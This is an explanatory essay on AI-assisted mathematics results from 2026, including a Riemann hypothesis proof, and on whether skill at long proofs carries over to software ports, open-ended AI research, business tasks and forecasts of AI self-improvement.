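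Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three AI-assisted results from 20 November by how "digested" they were. He ranked an unforced blowup for the Euler equations first because it had both a human-readable proof and a Lean version. The unforced Navier–Stokes result came second, with a readable but incomplete proof, and the Riemann proof, which existed only in Lean, came last. All three had heavy AI assistance, so AI use alone does not determine how well people can understand a result.

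### Can understanding follow?

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, expects the medallists' objections to become less convincing over time. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he points out that mathematicians already use theorems they don't fully understand. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully take in. He thinks a group of mathematicians may have to interpret an AI proof together, and that this could help them decide what is worth understanding.

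The Riemann proof supports the view that understanding can come after a proof. Alpöge expected others to simplify the proof greatly, and a much shorter version appeared within days. AI models also helped Michael Rubinstein explain the argument. But a shorter proof is not necessarily clearer. James Maynard has said the proof could rank among the highest achievements in mathematics, once people properly understand it.

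A human author can make this process much faster. When Buckmaster and Alpöge released their forced blowup results in September, Buckmaster explained some key ideas to Tao over the phone, which Tao called a refreshing change from AI-based communication. Tao has said that a human collaborator could help people digest the Riemann proof, according to UCLA's *Has AI cracked a 167-year-old math mystery?* (2026). This advantage is smaller than usual because Alpöge does not yet understand some parts that Claude worked out. It disappears if a company releases a proof that no person guided closely.

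The economist Filipe Campante argues that AI could make experts more valuable, because people will need someone to tell them what a proof means and whether to believe it. He bases this on an experiment with readers of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a German newspaper. Readers who had to distinguish real pictures from AI-generated ones afterwards trusted news less, including news in their own paper, but they visited its website more often and were more likely to keep their subscriptions.

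The comparison is encouraging for established mathematicians. It is a less convincing answer to the medallists, who also worry about students. A newspaper can sell more subscriptions to readers who want a reliable source, but a new expert needs years of training, often on problems that AI systems can now solve.

Gowers didn't sign for a different reason. He thinks the declaration comes close to saying that understanding is the correct goal for mathematicians, which would mean that many of them, including himself, are wrong about their own subject. M. Levent Doğan, a researcher at LMU Munich, agrees that understanding matters most but criticises the medallists for saying too little about universities and journals. These institutions reward people for publishing results, so he finds it strange to blame machines for producing results efficiently.

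### Value and capability

These arguments are about the value of an AI proof, not what AI systems can do. A private solution could harm a field, as Tao argues, even if the system that found it is extremely capable. People may also come to understand AI proofs, as Nguyen argues, even if the systems never build theory themselves. Whether or not people can read it, a Lean proof is equally good evidence that a system can help construct a long, valid argument.

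Gowers's group at Cambridge tried to make computers prove interesting theorems by studying how people find proofs. Language models can now prove such theorems without the group's insights, so Gowers says one of the main reasons for the project has disappeared. He still thinks it is worth understanding how people find proofs.

Reuse makes the two questions harder to separate. An AI system might define a new structure in Lean, and other AI systems might use it to prove further theorems before any human understands it. By Thurston's standard, this would not be progress until it advanced human understanding. But it would be strong evidence that AI systems can build theory, because they would have created a concept in one project and found it useful in the next.

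## Does success at long mathematics carry over to other long work?

The 2025 Olympiad medals drew interest partly because of what they might imply outside mathematics. In July 2026, Patel, who no longer thought Olympiad gold would amount to AGI, asked Grant Sanderson whether an AI could solve even a Millennium Prize problem and still be unable to do many ordinary jobs. AI systems have since produced proofs on two of those problems, and a few studies have tested similar systems on long work in other fields.

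### Why the ability might transfer

The same models do both mathematics and other long work. OpenAI's Olympiad model was a general-purpose language model, and Claude, which helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, also writes software. Some methods are shared too. In Google DeepMind's Aletheia, one copy of a model writes a proof and another looks for flaws, and programmers now use the same arrangement for code.

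Long proofs also require skills that sound general, such as planning, keeping track of what has been established and abandoning approaches that fail. Most of the facts Pharos verified played no part in its final proof. An agent that handles dead ends this well should be useful to an engineer looking for a bug.

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) applies this reasoning to AI research. Early in the year he expected superintelligence to take most of a decade. In November he thought AI was at most a couple of years from matching the best human AI researchers. According to the passages in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, he thinks AI research resembles the mathematics that AI is best at, because both have many fairly easy problems that can be solved with persistence and ideas from neighbouring fields. He also argues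 that AI has overtaken the best humans within a few years wherever developers could check its answers and have it practise thousands of times, and that AI research meets both conditions.

### Why it might not

Patel's argument depends on how easily people can check AI research. The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, calls a domain highly verifiable if machines can generate unlimited training data, check it almost perfectly, and do both in software without waiting for people or the physical world. Formal mathematics meets these conditions about as well as any domain. A model can try a lemma a thousand times in Lean, at little cost, and learn from each result, while a chemist may have to wait days for each new experiment.

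A mathematics problem also has a fixed goal. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis did not change during Levent Alpöge's six weeks with Claude, and a Lean proof of it settles whether it is true. A shop manager has no such statement to prove and may not find out for months whether a decision was good.

Scientists have often had to work without quick checks on their theories. Johannes Kepler noticed that the six known planets had five gaps between them and that there are exactly five Platonic solids, so he proposed that the solids fitted between the planets' spheres. The theory was beautiful, but accurate observations did not support it. Patel argues that scientists rely on judgment to keep a promising theory alive until it can be checked, and that nobody can yet describe this judgment well enough to use it in training.

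If the ability to do long mathematics transfers easily, AI should do about as well on long projects in other fields. If mathematics is a special case, success should depend on how much effort it takes to check each step.

### Half a million lines of code in 11 days

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. It was written in Zig, a programming language in which programmers manage memory by hand, and memory mistakes had caused many crashes. Rust, another language, catches many of these mistakes before the program runs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner used Claude to translate all 535,496 lines into Rust in 11 days. He estimates that the job would have taken a small team of engineers a year.

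Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. He then tried the process on three of the 1,448 files. When he started on the rest, copies of Claude soon began to undo one another's work, so he changed their instructions. He eventually had 64 copies working at once. For each change, one copy wrote the code and at least two others, which saw only the changed lines, looked for reasons it would fail. These reviewers found errors that the compiler, which turns code into a program a computer can run, had missed, including a change that would have released the same piece of memory twice.

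The writing took about two days, but none of the code worked yet. Claude then needed about 12 hours to fix some 1,600 compiler errors, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, and most of the remaining time went into making the program pass its tests. Bun's existing test suite had about a million checks and was written in a language that did not depend on Zig.

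Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, so he has an interest in the result. But outsiders can confirm that the new version exists and runs. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files inside his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and concluded that millions of devices were running the translated program.

The port is strong evidence that long AI projects can succeed outside mathematics, but it had most of the advantages of mathematics. The old program defined the goal, and a compiler and a test suite rejected mistakes within minutes. In both respects it resembles formalising an existing proof. Sumner chose the strategy and spent most of the 11 days watching the agents and correcting their instructions. Many of the files could be translated at the same time, so the first stage was less like one long task than the year-long estimate suggests.

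### Two research questions without a test suite

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on work with no such suite. The tasks were the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One concerned the "personas" that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables no longer resemble the data it was built for.

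For each question, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credits for experiments, and web access. It had to write a paper good enough for a top conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results from 1 to 6. The personas paper got a 2 and the other got a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished documents. Nine of the 11 team collaborators who answered had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not fix. The original authors found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own.

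The agents went wrong when those ideas ran into difficulty. The personas agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent used small tests to reject all six approaches it tried within 14 hours. With most of its time left, it decided to argue that no such detector could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

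More money or time would probably not have helped, since both agents finished with over half of their $3,000 unspent. Their stopping early is a problem for one part of Patel's forecast, his estimate that an automated researcher could do roughly 50 times as much work per week as a human.

The agents also failed despite criticism from AI reviewers. Their own reviewer never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, including that the examples looked hand-picked. But it listed these among many minor complaints, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the research. They could carry on with a flawed design, whereas a model writing a proof in Lean has to fix a rejected step before the proof can continue.

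Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the company's agent software. This agent used real examples of changed data, which was an improvement. But it spent its $3,000 in just over two days and had little left to test its best idea properly. The team saw much the same failures as before.

The study covered only two questions. The graders were coauthors of the study and knew that AI had written the papers, and some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. The agents had to submit a paper and could not report finding nothing, which may have pushed them towards weak negative results. But the scores were low enough that a somewhat kinder grader would still have rejected both papers.

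### How often researchers have to step in

OpenAI has published data on far more research tasks, though of a more limited kind. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But in the preceding six months, people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours.

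An AI classifier judged whether each task succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, so the data may overrepresent work that is easy to check. On the other hand, researchers may sometimes have intervened because they changed their minds, not because the agent needed help. OpenAI also reports that very little of what its agents wrote was high-level planning, so researchers were mostly handing over tasks they had already defined.

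Naam used the same data to estimate how long a task the models could complete without intervention. They succeeded 86% of the time on tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes. He estimates that their 80% horizon, the task length at which they succeed 80% of the time, was about 15 minutes over the first seven months of 2026, with July no better than the average. On METR's software tasks, Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of about three hours, or 12 times as long.

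Naam acknowledges that the comparison is not like for like. METR's agents work alone until a program scores them, while a researcher at OpenAI can step in before an agent has had time to recover. His figure therefore probably understates what the models could finish by themselves. The flat trend is also compatible with OpenAI's statement that success rates generally rose from January to July, if those rates include tasks where people helped.

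An 80% horizon of 15 minutes would be less discouraging than it sounds if failures do not accumulate at a constant rate. A constant rate would imply a 50% horizon of 47 minutes and a success rate of about one in 200 on six-hour tasks. But a sizeable share of OpenAI's successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks seems to have needed no help. Unless successes of any kind were very rare, the models must have done much better on long tasks than a constant rate predicts. They appear to be unreliable on short tasks and sometimes successful on long ones, as in METR's data.

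AI can speed up research even if people often have to intervene. METR spent three months inside Anthropic and guessed in November that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of a recent acceleration in the company's progress. Noahpinion points out that the estimate uses Anthropic's own index of capability and data that outsiders cannot see. According to Naam, Anthropic had earlier reported that Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of the company's research tasks but completed none fully autonomously. Alpöge's work with Claude was similar.

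### Shops and physics

The tests least like mathematics put AI in charge of a business. The 80,000 Hours episode *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* discusses simulated vending machines, a group of agents that organises live events, and a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. Its summary is that AI "still struggles to run a business". The episode predates July's security incident at Hugging Face, and therefore GPT-6 Astra's release. It also covers an OpenAI breakthrough in mathematics, and treats the difference between clean and messy work as an unresolved question for forecasters.

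The opinion piece in Defector calls results in physics "mixed" and mentions an OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens without producing a realistic quantum theory of gravity. This is a second-hand report of one small attempt. Nvidia's system used more tokens on six Olympiad problems, and OpenAI's agents used about 325 times as many on Navier–Stokes. The failure is therefore weak evidence of what a large effort could do. A success would also be harder to confirm than a proof, because a theory of gravity can be consistent and still be wrong about the universe.

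AI's progress in theoretical computer science has been more like its progress in pure mathematics. The field is also deductive, and the same piece reports a series of major AI results there in the weeks before December. The piece suggests that AI's progress follows a scale from deductive to inductive fields, with experiments mattering more towards the inductive end.

### Does the cost of checking predict success?

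The table puts the main cases in rough order, starting with those where a step is cheapest to check.

| Work | What checks a step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Lean | Proved, with expert guidance |
| Port of Bun | Compiler and about a million tests | In use on millions of devices |
| OpenAI's research tasks of 4 to 8 hours | Running the code, and a researcher's judgment | People intervened in over half of the successes |
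| Two open-ended AI research questions | Specialists reading the paper | Both rejected |
| Running a shop or café | Customers, suppliers and accounts, over weeks | Still a struggle in mid-2026 |

The order fits the prediction well, but the cases differ in other ways. The mathematical results came from some of the strongest models, including unreleased ones, while Kirgis and colleagues used public models released before GPT-6 Astra. Companies also publicise their successes, and nobody has counted the software ports that failed.

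AI research allows a fairer comparison, since some of its tasks are easy to check and others are not. One benchmark tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the success rate rose from about 20% in 2024 to the benchmark's limit 15 months later. Kirgis and colleagues also cite experiments in which agents beat human experts at making small language models train more efficiently. In each case a program could score the result. The agents failed when they had to decide what evidence would answer the question. This supports the view that how easily the work can be checked matters more than which field it belongs to.

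Easy checking does not guarantee success, though. Lean could check a proof of any Erdős problem, but GPT-6 Astra solved only 3% of those in Epoch AI's set within the budget.

The mathematical tests also left out much of what defeated the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested. On the lattice problem in First Proof, for example, the AI systems did not have to work out how much was true. If they had been asked to find an interesting result about lattices, they might have settled on a dull one too early, as the agents did with personas. The important difference may therefore be whether the goal is stated, and mathematics includes plenty of work of both kinds.

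### What this means for general agents

Sceptics have argued for years that current methods cannot produce capable general agents. Understanding AI describes two ways to interpret the Riemann proof in that debate. The first is that the proof is a sign that superintelligence may be close. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, called the Riemann hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". The second is that the ability needed for the proof may not extend far beyond fields like mathematics and coding, so AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still be bad at planning a wedding.

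The Bun port and the proofs are hard to reconcile with the claim that systems built on language models cannot keep long work on course. But these systems may do so only when people have set the goal and something quickly rejects mistakes. The tests of research and business support this weaker sceptical claim, but there are few of them, and most used models from mid-2026 or earlier.

Patel (2026) accepts part of this in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*. He agrees that missing learning abilities make models less productive, and that people are wrong to think GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work. His forecast relies on AI first becoming excellent at AI research and then developing systems that are good at everything else. On that account, skill does not have to transfer to other work by itself, because AI researchers, human or automated, would develop systems that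 can do that work. The results from Kirgis and colleagues are therefore more relevant to his forecast than those from the café, since they concern AI research, the kind of work it most depends on.

People who follow the evidence closely still disagree about how far this will go. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that AI improving itself will produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Daniel Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Their predictions for 2027 will be easier to check. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots well enough to fold laundry at about human speed. But Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.
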